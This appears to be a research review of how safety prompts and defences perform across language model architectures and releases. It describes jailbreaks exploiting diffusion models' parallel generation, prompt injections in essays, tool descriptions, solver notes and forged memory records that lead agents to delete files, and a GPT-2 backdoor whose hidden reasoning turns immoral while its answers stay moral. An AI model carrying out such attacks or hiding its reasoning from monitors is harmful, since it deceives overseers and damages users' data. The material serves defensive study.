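Deliberative alignment teaches a model one fixed policy. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues instead trained models to reason about the ranking of system and user instructions, so that a developer could later supply any rules in the system prompt. Their training examples use rules that a simple program can check, such as writing only in lowercase letters, and none concerns safety. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, the program checks whether the answer obeys the system prompt, and reinforcement learning makes traces that lead to correct answers more likely.

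The researchers then put the same safety rules in the system prompt and tested the models on adversarial requests. The table shows attack success rates with the rules alone, with an added reminder that the system prompt takes precedence, and with the rules and reminder after training. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the trained models answered.

| Model | Rules | Rules and reminder | Both, after training | Harmless answered, after training |
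|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.25% | 73.25% | 54.65% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.45% | 64.05% | 41.25% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.40% | 49.60% | 31.80% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.30% | 38.15% | 23.95% | 96.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 90.20% | 88.05% | 71.10% | 96.0% |

Attack success fell by 14 to 23 points on all five models compared with the same prompt before training, and the models still answered almost all the harmless requests. However, the comparison doesn't include a trained model without the safety rules, so part of the drop could have come from the training making the models somewhat safer in general, rather than from the rules.

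A further experiment on Qwen3-8B suggests that reasoning mattered. When the researchers trained and tested the model without reasoning, attack success was even lower, at 27.6%, but the model answered only 77.6% of harmless requests. By the same calculation as before, d′ is 1.35 without reasoning and 2.20 with it. The version that reasoned was much better at telling which requests the rules covered, an ability that written rules alone usually fail to improve.

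When system and user instructions conflicted, the share of traces that explicitly discussed how the two related also rose, from 68.1% to 91.5%. Making the trained model reason longer brought no significant further gain. Ri and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning did not change how their models handled safety decisions. What a model has learned to reason about seems to matter more than how long it reasons. A developer can use the system prompt to ask a model to reason about how the instructions relate, but on most of these models this achieved much less than training.

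### Reasoning without readable text

Some experimental models reason without writing anything down. In ordinary reasoning, the model converts its last hidden state into a token and then reads that token back as a vector. A continuous-thought model skips the token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the step as

next input = g(hₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, and g either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of steps, the model starts to write its answer as normal text. One such model, COCONUT, learns this in stages, as its training gradually replaces parts of a written trace with hidden states. Another, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. It matched written reasoning on a set of school maths problems while using about a third as many tokens.

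A safety prompt still reaches such a model as text, and the model's hidden states can carry information from the rules, as in any other model. But a developer can no longer insert an English sentence into the trace or read it to check whether the model considered the rules. A provider also could not produce training examples for deliberative alignment in the usual way, because those examples consist of written reasoning about a policy.

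Safety research on these models has barely begun. Ramjee (2026) notes in *Ulterior Motives* that the papers introducing COCONUT, CODI and a third design, Huginn, contain no safety evaluations. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, to reason in the COCONUT style about social situations. One special token made the model's hidden reasoning immoral while its answers stayed moral, and a second made the answers follow that reasoning. With the first token alone, 91.7% of the answers were moral, compared with 94.2% with neither token and 12.4% with both. Someone who checked only the answers would have been unlikely to notice the first token's effect.

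A simple classifier could tell with 89.4% accuracy from the first reasoning vector whether the first token was present, even though the answers looked alike. By the sixth and last vector, accuracy had fallen to 58.3%, not far above chance, so a monitor for such a model would have to look at the early steps. The immoral reasoning was planted deliberately in a tiny model, so it is unclear whether this method would work on a large model with problems that arose on their own. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. It found that the vectors in models of up to eight billion parameters had a structure similar to that of written reasoning, and that adjusting them directly improved the models' reasoning.

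## What happens when models do not write from left to right

Almost all the models discussed so far write their answers one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, often several blanks at a time, which makes it fast. Google released an open model of this kind, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026, and Tech Times' *Google's DiffusionGemma Generates Text 4x Faster* (2026) reports that it works on 256 tokens at once. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, a commercial model that produces over 1,000 tokens per second and is used by early customers for voice and chat support. A company could well move its customer-service assistant's safety prompt to such a model.

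### How a diffusion model writes

In the most common design, each blank is a special mask token. On every pass, the model predicts a token for each blank, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and turns the rest back into blanks. An invented six-word answer could develop like this:

| Pass | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 1 | ___ parcel ___ ___ ___ Monday |
| 2 | Your parcel ___ arrive ___ Monday |
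| 3 | Your parcel will arrive on Monday |

On the second pass, the model chose "arrive" when "Monday" was already in place to its right. A left-to-right model can't do this, because it predicts each token from the ones before it:

left to right: p(token i | prompt, tokens 1 to i − 1)

diffusion: p(token i | prompt, all tokens filled in so far, on either side)

The safety prompt remains in the input on every pass. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) explains that many models also divide a long answer into blocks. These models fill each block by diffusion but work through the blocks from left to right.

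### What existing safeguards assume

In a left-to-right model, the first few words of a refusal largely determine what comes next. After "Sorry, I can't", the most probable continuation is the rest of a refusal. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that safety training mainly affects these first few tokens. That can be enough to produce a full refusal, because the model has to write them before anything else.

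A diffusion model can fill in the middle of an answer before the beginning is fixed, so it need not generate a refusal first. It also doesn't process its output in order, so a phrase near the end can influence the opening words. An opening refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will refuse.

Diffusion models also make it harder to stop an answer midway. A filter can check a left-to-right answer as it appears because the text so far has no gaps, whereas a half-finished diffusion answer has gaps throughout. Generating in blocks partly solves this, since a filter can check each finished block before the next one starts.

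Attacks that exploit parallel generation have bypassed the safety training of diffusion models, and one succeeded more than 80% of the time on each of the three models that Jeung and colleagues tested. Jailbreaks built for left-to-right models may fail on diffusion models, according to *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), although this protection is incomplete.

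### When a refusal forms

In practice, diffusion models depart from left-to-right order less than they could. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) had the open model LLaDA write 128-token answers in 32 steps and found that it filled them in roughly from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the words "sorry" and "can't" in the output of LLaDA and another open model, Dream, and found them concentrated in the first 8% of steps and near the beginning of the answer.

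Wang, Shi and colleagues separated the effect of timing from that of position by fixing a refusal phrase in the answer before the first pass and varying where they put it. They used a version of LLaDA without safety training, which gave unsafe answers to 86.26% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 7.67% with the phrase at the beginning of the answer and to 41.85% with it three quarters of the way through. A refusal set before the first pass therefore helps wherever it appears in the answer, but most at the beginning.

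In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, refusal words became likely at some point, but the model kept them in only 4.1%. This refusal signal was weaker and lasted for fewer steps than in safe answers. Fixing a refusal word in place as soon as the signal had appeared early and persisted lowered attack success on both models without any training. A safety prompt would presumably have to strengthen the signal during the first few passes to have much effect.

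### A2D: refusing at any position

Jeung and colleagues compared LLaDA's token probabilities with those of the same model before safety training. The two differed greatly in the first steps, but the difference shrank quickly, whatever order the model used to fill in the blanks. Safety training therefore does little to counter harmful text that appears later.

Their method, A2D, trains the model to refuse at any position and on any pass. The researchers blank out a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and train the model to fill every blank with an end-of-text token. With safe answers, the model learns to restore the original words. They used 30,000 examples and compared A2D with ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to give whole refusals. The table shows average attack success across plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack.

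| Model | Original | Refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 2.8% |

Refusal training made almost no difference against the attack that exploits parallel generation, while A2D lowered the attack's success rate to between 0% and 3.5%. Scores for general knowledge, maths and coding stayed close to those of the original models. The order of generation still mattered somewhat. One automated attack on LLaDA with A2D succeeded 22.5% of the time when the model wrote from left to right and 8.8% when it wrote from right to left.

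A2D also restores a way to stop an answer midway. The probability of the end-of-text token rises when harmful content appears, so a developer who can read that probability can use it to decide when to stop the answer. When this probability was checked at the first blank on the first pass, LLaDA-1.5 rejected harmful requests six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless ones.

A2D refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest. But on 70 longer harmless requests that looked harmful, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose. Counting refusals in diffusion models also requires care, because an answer that simply ends contains no refusal phrase. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a check for opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of one set of LLaDA's answers to harmful requests, while a judge model found them in 97.5% of the same answers.

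### MOSA: refusing in the middle

Xie, Song and Luo concentrate on the middle of the answer, which they define as tokens 20 to 60. In their experiments, tampering with the middle of LLaDA's answers did more harm than tampering with the beginning, but attackers who could only write prompts had little control over the middle. Their method, MOSA, therefore uses reinforcement learning to place a refusal there. The reward is

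highest log p(refusal sentence) − highest log p(harmful sentence)

where each term takes the best-fitting position within the window. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Each refusal sentence finishes with an end-of-text token, so even an answer that begins badly soon stops.

MOSA's training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two A100 chips. On one set of requests, eight jailbreak methods succeeded an average of 73.3% of the time against the original LLaDA. The same training aimed at the first tokens lowered this to 29.6%, and MOSA lowered it to 6.8%. MOSA was weakest against attacks that hide the harmful intent in a story or metaphor. The maths score fell from 69.8 to 68.3 and the coding score from 32.8 to 30.4, but neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

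The explanation for MOSA's success is less certain than the result. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the beginning of the answer, not the middle, has the greatest influence on safety. They inserted the same phrase at every position, whereas Xie, Song and Luo used different phrases for the beginning and the middle, so the latter comparison mixes the effects of position and wording. MOSA and A2D have the same average on LLaDA, but the averages are not directly comparable because the two teams used different attacks and judges. The eight attacks used to test MOSA did not include the one that exploits parallel generation, where A2D made the most difference.

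### DiffuGuard: changing how the blanks are filled

A2D and MOSA both retrain the model. DiffuGuard changes only the process of generation, in two ways.

The usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions can favour a harmful answer, because a confident "Here" wins over a slightly less confident "Sorry". Li and colleagues therefore add some randomness to the choice:

score = (1 − α) · confidence + α · random number

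The weight α is largest on the first pass and falls steadily to zero on the last. On one set of jailbreaks, choosing entirely at random lowered attack success on LLaDA from 23.95% to 20.65%, but it also lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 74.68% to 63.91%. The declining weight kept most of the safety gain and lost much less accuracy, with attack success at 21.00% and maths accuracy at 71.65%.

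The other change is a check after the first block. DiffuGuard compares the model's hidden states for the full input with those for the plain request inside it. If they differ too much, it blanks out part of the block and has the model fill it in again without the tokens it chose before. On LLaDA, this step cut the success rate of the attack that exploits parallel generation from 98.08% to 51.92%. A deployed system would first have to separate the plain request from the surrounding text, which is easier in an experiment built from known requests.

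Li and colleagues also tested a self-reminder, alone and together with DiffuGuard. The table shows average attack success over six sets of attacks.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.14% | 30.36% | 31.13% | 17.50% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.73% | 28.19% | 31.99% | 13.35% |
| MMaDA | 62.73% | 39.65% | 40.40% | 18.34% |
| Dream | 34.85% | 34.01% | 7.57% | 9.44% |

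The paper's headline result, a fall in average attack success from 47.9% to 14.7%, comes from combining DiffuGuard with a self-reminder. DiffuGuard alone reduced the average to 27.8%. On three of the four models, the self-reminder alone, a few sentences of plain English, did slightly better than DiffuGuard, and the two together did much better than either. On Dream, adding the self-reminder to DiffuGuard made attacks a little more successful.

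### Plain safety prompts on diffusion models

The self-reminder did poorly on Dream for two reasons. Four of the six sets of attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time without any defence, so the prompt could prevent little. The other two sets, which were made for diffusion models, succeeded about 99% of the time with or without the prompt.

*Beyond the Prompt* tested the self-reminder on nine sets of harmful requests. More of these requests worked against undefended Dream. The paper also tested a machine-optimised suffix of the kind Zhou and colleagues introduced. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless XSTest requests that a model refused.

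| Model | Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 63.29% | 12.22% |
| | Self-reminder | 28.41% | 20.56% |
| | Optimised suffix | 43.46% | 28.33% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | None | 61.05% | 10.00% |
| | Self-reminder | 26.62% | 20.56% |
| | Optimised suffix | 42.53% | 28.33% |
| Dream | None | 44.27% | 28.33% |
| | Self-reminder | 13.86% | 27.49% |
| | Optimised suffix | 17.34% | 57.97% |

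The self-reminder eliminated between 55% and 69% of the successful attacks. Its inventors had measured reductions of between 20% and 77% on left-to-right models. The comparison is rough because the attacks were different, but a prompt written for ChatGPT in 2023 evidently still has a substantial effect on models that do not write from left to right. The self-reminder, which is readable text, also beat the optimised suffix on both measures on all three models, as one would expect if meaning carries over better than a particular string of tokens.

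The prompt hardly helped against the attack that exploits parallel generation, which still succeeded 89% to 95% of the time here and over 97% in Li and colleagues' tests. The benefit against another attack made for diffusion models depended on the model. In the same tests, the self-reminder lowered that attack's success rate from 87.69% to 15.00% on LLaDA-1.5, but only from 99.23% to 98.65% on Dream.

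*Beyond the Prompt* proposes a detector, ReFuse, that can reject such requests before the model generates any text. A diffusion model has hidden states for the blanks in its answer from the start, and these already reflect the request. ReFuse trains one simple classifier on them and another on the hidden states of the prompt, then combines their scores. On LLaDA, the attack that exploits parallel generation succeeded 63.43% of the time against the prompt classifier alone, but 8.57% against the combination. Average attack success fell to 3.31%, and over-refusal rose by about three points. On Dream, attack success was 13.23% with ReFuse, barely better than with the self-reminder, and ReFuse refused more harmless requests. Classifiers trained on LLaDA also worked on LLaDA-1.5, and vice versa, but the two models are closely related.

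All these defences need access to the model's internals or its generation process, so a developer who rents a model can add only the prompt. The tests also used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. None included DiffusionGemma or Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times larger than Inception's first model.

### State-space and mixture-of-experts models

State-space models, such as Mamba, usually write from left to right, but they keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token instead of using attention over all earlier tokens. A safety prompt at the beginning could therefore fade from the summary during a long conversation, but no one appears to have published a test of a written safety prompt on a state-space model.

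There is evidence that refusal works similarly in state-space models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction found in an ordinary model and translated into a Mamba model's state also controlled refusal there. A detector built on such signals lowered the success rate of one attack on Falcon-Mamba from 98.0% to 5.0%. If a safety prompt works mainly by pushing a model towards refusal, a state-space model has a similar mechanism for it to act on, but it is unknown whether the effect would be as strong.

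A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *RASET* (2026) found that telling a model to refuse hardly changed which experts it used, whereas changing the topic of the request changed the selection a great deal. A safety prompt therefore seems to act mostly within the experts that would have handled the request anyway, rather than by bringing special safety experts into use. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found a few experts that one model used more often for harmful requests, but in the other models such experts were a poor guide to what controls refusal.

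Safety prompts have had mixed results on mixture-of-experts models. One such model, OLMoE, had a relatively high attack success rate under every system prompt in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Another, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a higher attack success rate when Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues added safety rules. These models also differ from others in their training, and no study seems to have tested the same safety prompt on two models that differ only in whether they use experts.

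## How one safety prompt performs on different models

Several teams have tested the same safety prompt on several models. These tests resemble what happens when a developer copies a prompt to a new model, because the wording, the task and the attacks stay the same. But the models differ in many ways at once, so the tests are better at showing how much a prompt's effect varies than at explaining why.

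### The same words, very different results

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested five open models on reporting a solver's verdict. The solver is a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. A second program checks the verdict, and the model only has to report it to the user. An attacker who can write in the formula, or in a note next to it, tries to make the model report the opposite. The researchers' hardened system prompt tells the model to treat the verdict as authoritative and the formula and notes as untrusted, and to ignore any instructions in them.

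Each rate in the table comes from 96 attacks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Attack success, no prompt | Attack success, with prompt | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% | 56% |

The prompt helped every model a great deal, but not equally. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama were almost equally vulnerable without it, but with it, about 6 attacks succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 and 23 on Llama. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the 96 attacks used only four different texts and so were not fully independent.

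One adaptive attack succeeded 43% of the time on average and another 22%, compared with 14% for the ordinary attacks. In about half of the ordinary attacks that succeeded, the model stated the verdict correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a check on the stated verdict would have missed them. Huang and Deng recommend having a program derive the conclusion from the verdict instead of the model.

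*SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) compares two safety prompts on seven large models. The tasks look like ordinary programming work, such as testing a filter for toxic text, but the model can complete them only by writing harmful text itself. The first prompt is a general rule to check whether a request is harmful and refuse if it is. The second, also called SafeRedirect, is written for such tasks and tells the model to let the task fail, reply "Refused." and leave the blanks in the data unfilled. The table shows how often each model produced unsafe output in 300 trials.

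| Model | No prompt | General rule | SafeRedirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.7% | 91.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7% | 54.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 69.3% | 59.3% | 26.7% |

SafeRedirect did better than the general rule on every model, but MiniMax still produced unsafe output in 25% to 29% of trials, depending on the task. These rates count only output that a judge model gave the highest of five harmfulness scores, so they exclude milder failures. The experiments did not include harmless tasks, so they did not measure how much useful work SafeRedirect would block.

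The results for Grok show that judging a model by one prompt can be misleading. SafeRedirect eliminated 96% of Grok's unsafe output, but a developer who had tried only the general rule might have concluded that Grok ignores safety prompts.

### An average effect close to zero

A safety prompt had much less effect in *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models on 245 tasks that involve outside tools, such as looking up share prices or managing code. The models reached these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting the two. Every task contained one attack, usually in a tool or its description. The safety prompt, placed before the user's request, was a long list of warnings about harmful commands, passwords and suspicious tool calls.

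With the safety prompt, the average attack success rate fell only from 39.88% to 38.65%, which was not statistically significant. The rate fell on seven models and rose on six. The largest fall was 8.98 percentage points on o4-mini, or 22 tasks out of 245, and the largest rise was 5.30 points on Kimi-K2, or 13 tasks. Other changes were tiny. GPT-4o's fall of 0.81 points amounts to two tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise of 0.01 points is less than one task, so its rate was effectively unchanged.

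Many of these differences could be due to chance. If a model's true attack success rate were 40% both times, two independent runs of 245 tasks would still differ by more than 4.4 points about a third of the time. Using the same tasks in both runs, as Zong and colleagues did, reduces this noise but does not remove it. Only o4-mini's fall is much larger than 4.4 points, and among 13 models one such result could easily occur by chance.

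With the prompt, the rate fell on seven of the nine proprietary models and rose on all four open ones, although the two groups had been about equally vulnerable without it. If the six increases had been distributed at random among the 13 models, they would have included all four open models only about 2% of the time. But four models is still a very small sample, and openness itself may not be the cause.

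The small average also combines large effects in opposite directions. Attack success fell by 21.5 points for attacks that make tools run harmful commands and by 21.4 points for attempts to steal passwords and other credentials. It rose by 9.4 points for malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones and by 7.3 points for tool descriptions worded to influence the model's choice. The prompt contains explicit warnings about commands and credentials but no advice on choosing between similar tools. This may explain why it did not reduce the success of the last two types of attack, but not why their success increased.

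A safety prompt can work much better for models that use tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection on models that carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. Against a set of highly successful attacks, adding safety instructions lowered the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also worsened the models' ordinary work by varying amounts. That is a reduction of three quarters, compared with 3% in MCP-SafetyBench. The two studies used different attacks, models and wording, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most.

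### Prompts tuned on one model

Developers usually adjust a safety prompt on the model they have. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) automated this process and then applied the finished prompt to other models. They studied a university course where a language model grades essays and some students hide instructions in theirs to get full marks. The model uses the prompt to decide whether an essay contains hidden instructions.

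AEGIS improves attacks and defences in turn. It first searches for injections that raise an essay's grade and escape detection, then has a model criticise the detection prompt's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds of this on GPT-4.1-mini and tested the resulting prompt on real student essays, 143 with injections and 100 without. They then used the same prompt on three other models.

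| Model | Injections detected, first prompt | Injections detected, final prompt | False alarms, final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8% | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% | 8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 0% |

(The paper's results for false alarms call the second model Gemini-2.0-flash, apparently by mistake.)

The final prompt is a paragraph of ordinary English, the kind of text that should carry over best. It improved detection on every model, but a developer who moved it from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1-nano would have gone from catching most injections to missing most of them. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest detection rate, but that rate overstates the effect of tuning because the model already caught 62% of the injections with the first prompt. Tuning added 36 points, about as much as the 35 it added on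 flash-lite.

A low detection rate can mean that the prompt suits the model badly or that the model is bad at the task. Liu and colleagues also ran AEGIS from the start on the weaker models, which helps tell these explanations apart. After four rounds, flash-lite detected 89% of injections with its own prompt, but nano detected only 34%. Nano therefore seems to be the weaker model, while flash-lite could do the task with a differently worded prompt.

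However, flash-lite's own prompt also raised its false-alarm rate from 0% to 19%. The measure d′ describes how well a model separates two kinds of input. Counting zero false alarms in 100 essays as half of one, a common correction, gives flash-lite a d′ of about 2.3 with the borrowed prompt and 2.1 with its own. GPT-4.1-mini's is 2.2, and nano's is 1.5 with the borrowed prompt and 1.1 with its own. These figures are rough, but they suggest that flash-lite could recognise injections about as well as GPT-4.1-mini with either prompt, and that the borrowed prompt set its threshold for flagging them too high.

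This matches what Gupta and Tanwisuth found for refusals, where the wording mainly changed how readily a model refused. It also means that a prompt can make a model flag harmless text. The second-round AEGIS prompt wrongly flagged 12% of clean essays on GPT-4.1-mini and 49% on Gemini-2.5-flash.

Pan and colleagues found that models can depend on different parts of the same prompt. They removed or simplified one part of SafeRedirect at a time and measured unsafe output on three models after each change.

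| Version of SafeRedirect | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.0% | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| No permission to let the task fail | 49.3% | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| No fixed reply | 81.7% | 2.7% | 40.3% |
| No instruction to leave blanks unfilled | 3.0% | 23.3% | 50.3% |
| Only a general description of when it applies | 90.3% | 15.3% | 50.0% |

A developer who used Kimi could have deleted the fixed reply "Refused." because the prompt worked just as well without it, but the shortened prompt would have been almost useless on Grok. Shortening a prompt for one model can therefore remove the words that make it work on another, and testing only on the first model would not reveal the problem.

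### What might explain the spread

Baseline vulnerability, the attack success rate without the prompt, does not predict very well what share of successful attacks the prompt will prevent. In Huang and Deng's tests, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama had about the same rate without the prompt but very different rates with it. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Grok had the highest rate of unsafe output without a prompt and one of the lower rates with SafeRedirect, while Gemini and MiniMax had lower rates than Grok without a prompt and much higher rates with SafeRedirect.

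Very unsafe models do not necessarily gain the most from a safety prompt either, even though they have plenty of room to improve. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, to 72 models planning the actions of a simulated hospital robot. When they tried Xie and colleagues' self-reminder on the least safe models, violations fell only modestly.

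Another possible explanation is skill at following instructions. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is why SafeRedirect worked so well on GPT-5.2, and Liu and colleagues note that their prompt did better on stronger models. The idea is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that a reminder about which instructions take priority helped Qwen3.6 but not the small Phi-4-mini. But neither team measured the skill separately, so there is a risk of circular reasoning if a model is judged good at following instructions because the safety prompt worked on it.

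The same skill could help an attacker, since a prompt injection is also an instruction. When a user insisted that a correct verdict was wrong, gpt-oss never gave in, while Llama contradicted the verdict 62% of the time. Yet without the hardened prompt, injections misled gpt-oss more often than any other model, so its resistance to user pressure evidently did not extend to instructions in a note.

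There is better evidence that the kind of attack matters. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the self-reminder on three open models against seven attacks. For three of the attacks, the table gives the success rate without the reminder, the rate with it, and the proportional reduction.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
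|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string added to the request | 18.0% → 5.0% (72%) | 36.8% → 8.5% (77%) | 50.0% → 19.5% (61%) |
| Request nested inside another task | 39.0% → 4.0% (90%) | 61.0% → 47.0% (23%) | 75.0% → 39.0% (48%) |
| Skeleton Key, a published jailbreak | 52.0% → 31.6% (39%) | 42.9% → 42.9% (0%) | 65.3% → 43.9% (33%) |

The self-reminder works better on Qwen than on any other model against the first attack, but worse against each of the other two. No single number can describe how well it transfers to Qwen, because that depends on which attacks the model will face.

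The effect of Pan and colleagues' general rule also varied within a single model, Grok. The rule removed none of the unsafe output on the programming tasks, but prevented about 64% of otherwise successful attacks that disguised a request as computer code. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) covers six models and ten languages, and reports that asking a model to check for unsafe answers worked better for some languages and models than for others.

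These explanations can all be partly true, and no study has varied one factor while holding the rest constant. A model's behaviour may be a better guide than any single trait, and Helm and colleagues use it to choose defences for new models.

### Small samples and misleading judges

Some apparent agreement between models rests on very little data. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven open models but tested a self-reminder on only two, with 20 prompts each. With the reminder, successful attacks fell from 10 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Two successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, so the reminder could still be much less effective on one model than on the other. Niloy and Rahaman say they cannot establish whether the defence works across model families.

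They also tried having each model paraphrase the request before answering it. Successful attacks fell from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 10 to 12 on Mistral-7B. A rise of two means little by itself, but the difference between 1 and 12 is large, if the scoring was right.

The results of these defence tests may be misleading, because the researchers scored them with a simple program that looked for stock refusal phrases and recognised only straight apostrophes. A refusal such as "I can't help" counted as a successful attack if it contained a curly apostrophe. In the study's main tests, scoring with this program produced attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which looks like a serious loss of safety from one release to the next. When a language model judged the content of the answers instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

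At least 49 of the attacks counted as successes against Llama-3.1-8B were actually refusals containing curly apostrophes. The model's attack success rate without a defence was therefore probably too high in the defence tests as well, and some of the improvement could come from the self-reminder changing how the model phrased its refusals. Errors like this affect some models more than others, so they can make models appear to differ when they don't. Reading a sample of each model's answers by hand would quickly reveal the problem.

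### Variation is not decay

Most of these studies compare models that were available at about the same time, so they measure how results vary between models and cannot show whether safety prompts become less effective as models advance. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano belong to the same generation from the same company, yet the AEGIS prompt detected 84% of injections on one and 15% on the other.

This variation also makes decay hard to detect. If a prompt's effect drops sharply after an upgrade, the prompt may just suit the new model badly, and the next release could restore the effect. To show decay, researchers would have to test the same prompt against the same attacks on several successive releases and find that its effect shrinks more consistently than ordinary differences between models would explain.

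## How long safety prompts last as models are replaced

To find out how long a safety prompt keeps working, researchers have to test each new model with and without it. Most studies that follow models over time use no safety prompt, so they measure the models' own safety. The few that test a written defence mostly test it at only one date.

### The models' own safety from release to release

Newer models are not always safer. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 harmful requests, half of them with pictures. Four models answered these requests, and later four newer models from the same companies did too. Human annotators rated how harmful the answers were.

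GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4% to 7% of the requests, depending on whether they included a picture, while GPT-5 did so for 26% or 27%. The rate was below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's Pixtral models improved somewhat but were the least safe in both rounds, and Alibaba's Qwen models hardly changed. The size of the increases is uncertain because the researchers also report overall increases of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which do not match these rates. The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests outright, which is consistent with a rise in harmful answers.

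*Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) also measures the models' own safety. It reports that GPT-5 models refused an attack that had succeeded on 58% of requests to GPT-4o, but that a variant of the attack still succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini.

### A written defence on a changing model

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured both the effect of written defences and changes in undefended models. This Leong is an independent researcher, not the one who led the work on chat templates. In the experiments, an assistant that manages files has a tool for deleting them. Its memory holds a legitimate record with an instruction to keep the files, and an attacker adds a forged record with an instruction to delete them. The attack succeeds if the model calls the deletion tool.

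On GPT-4.1-mini, a defence written into the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1%, with 100 trials per condition. Prompt defences also brought the rate to 0% on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, an adaptive attacker that did not know the defence's wording defeated the strongest single defence on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 queries. A similar attacker did not succeed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries.

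These results show what the defences did at one time, and the rates without defences later changed a great deal. On a related task, GPT-4.1-mini made the unwanted call in 79% of trials in June 2026 and in none of 2,414 trials in August. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 100% in July to 0% in August. GPT-5.2's rose from 0% in July to 24% in mid-August, then was 9% two days later. The experiments used different scripts, wordings or conditions, so the models may have changed less than these rates did.

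Some providers return an identifier for the system that produced an answer. With the same system prompt and the same kind of attack, GPT-4.1 called the deletion tool in 16 of 74 trials under one identifier and in 1 of 126 under another. The same model name can evidently cover systems that differ in safety, so the model behind a safety prompt may change without any announcement.

A developer would have been wrong to delete the defence when the attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini without it fell to zero, because other attacks still worked. In August, when one set of attacks no longer worked on the model, 50 differently worded attacks led it to make calls that would have deleted the protected folder in 41.4% of trials. In October, another set of forged records succeeded in all 150 trials.

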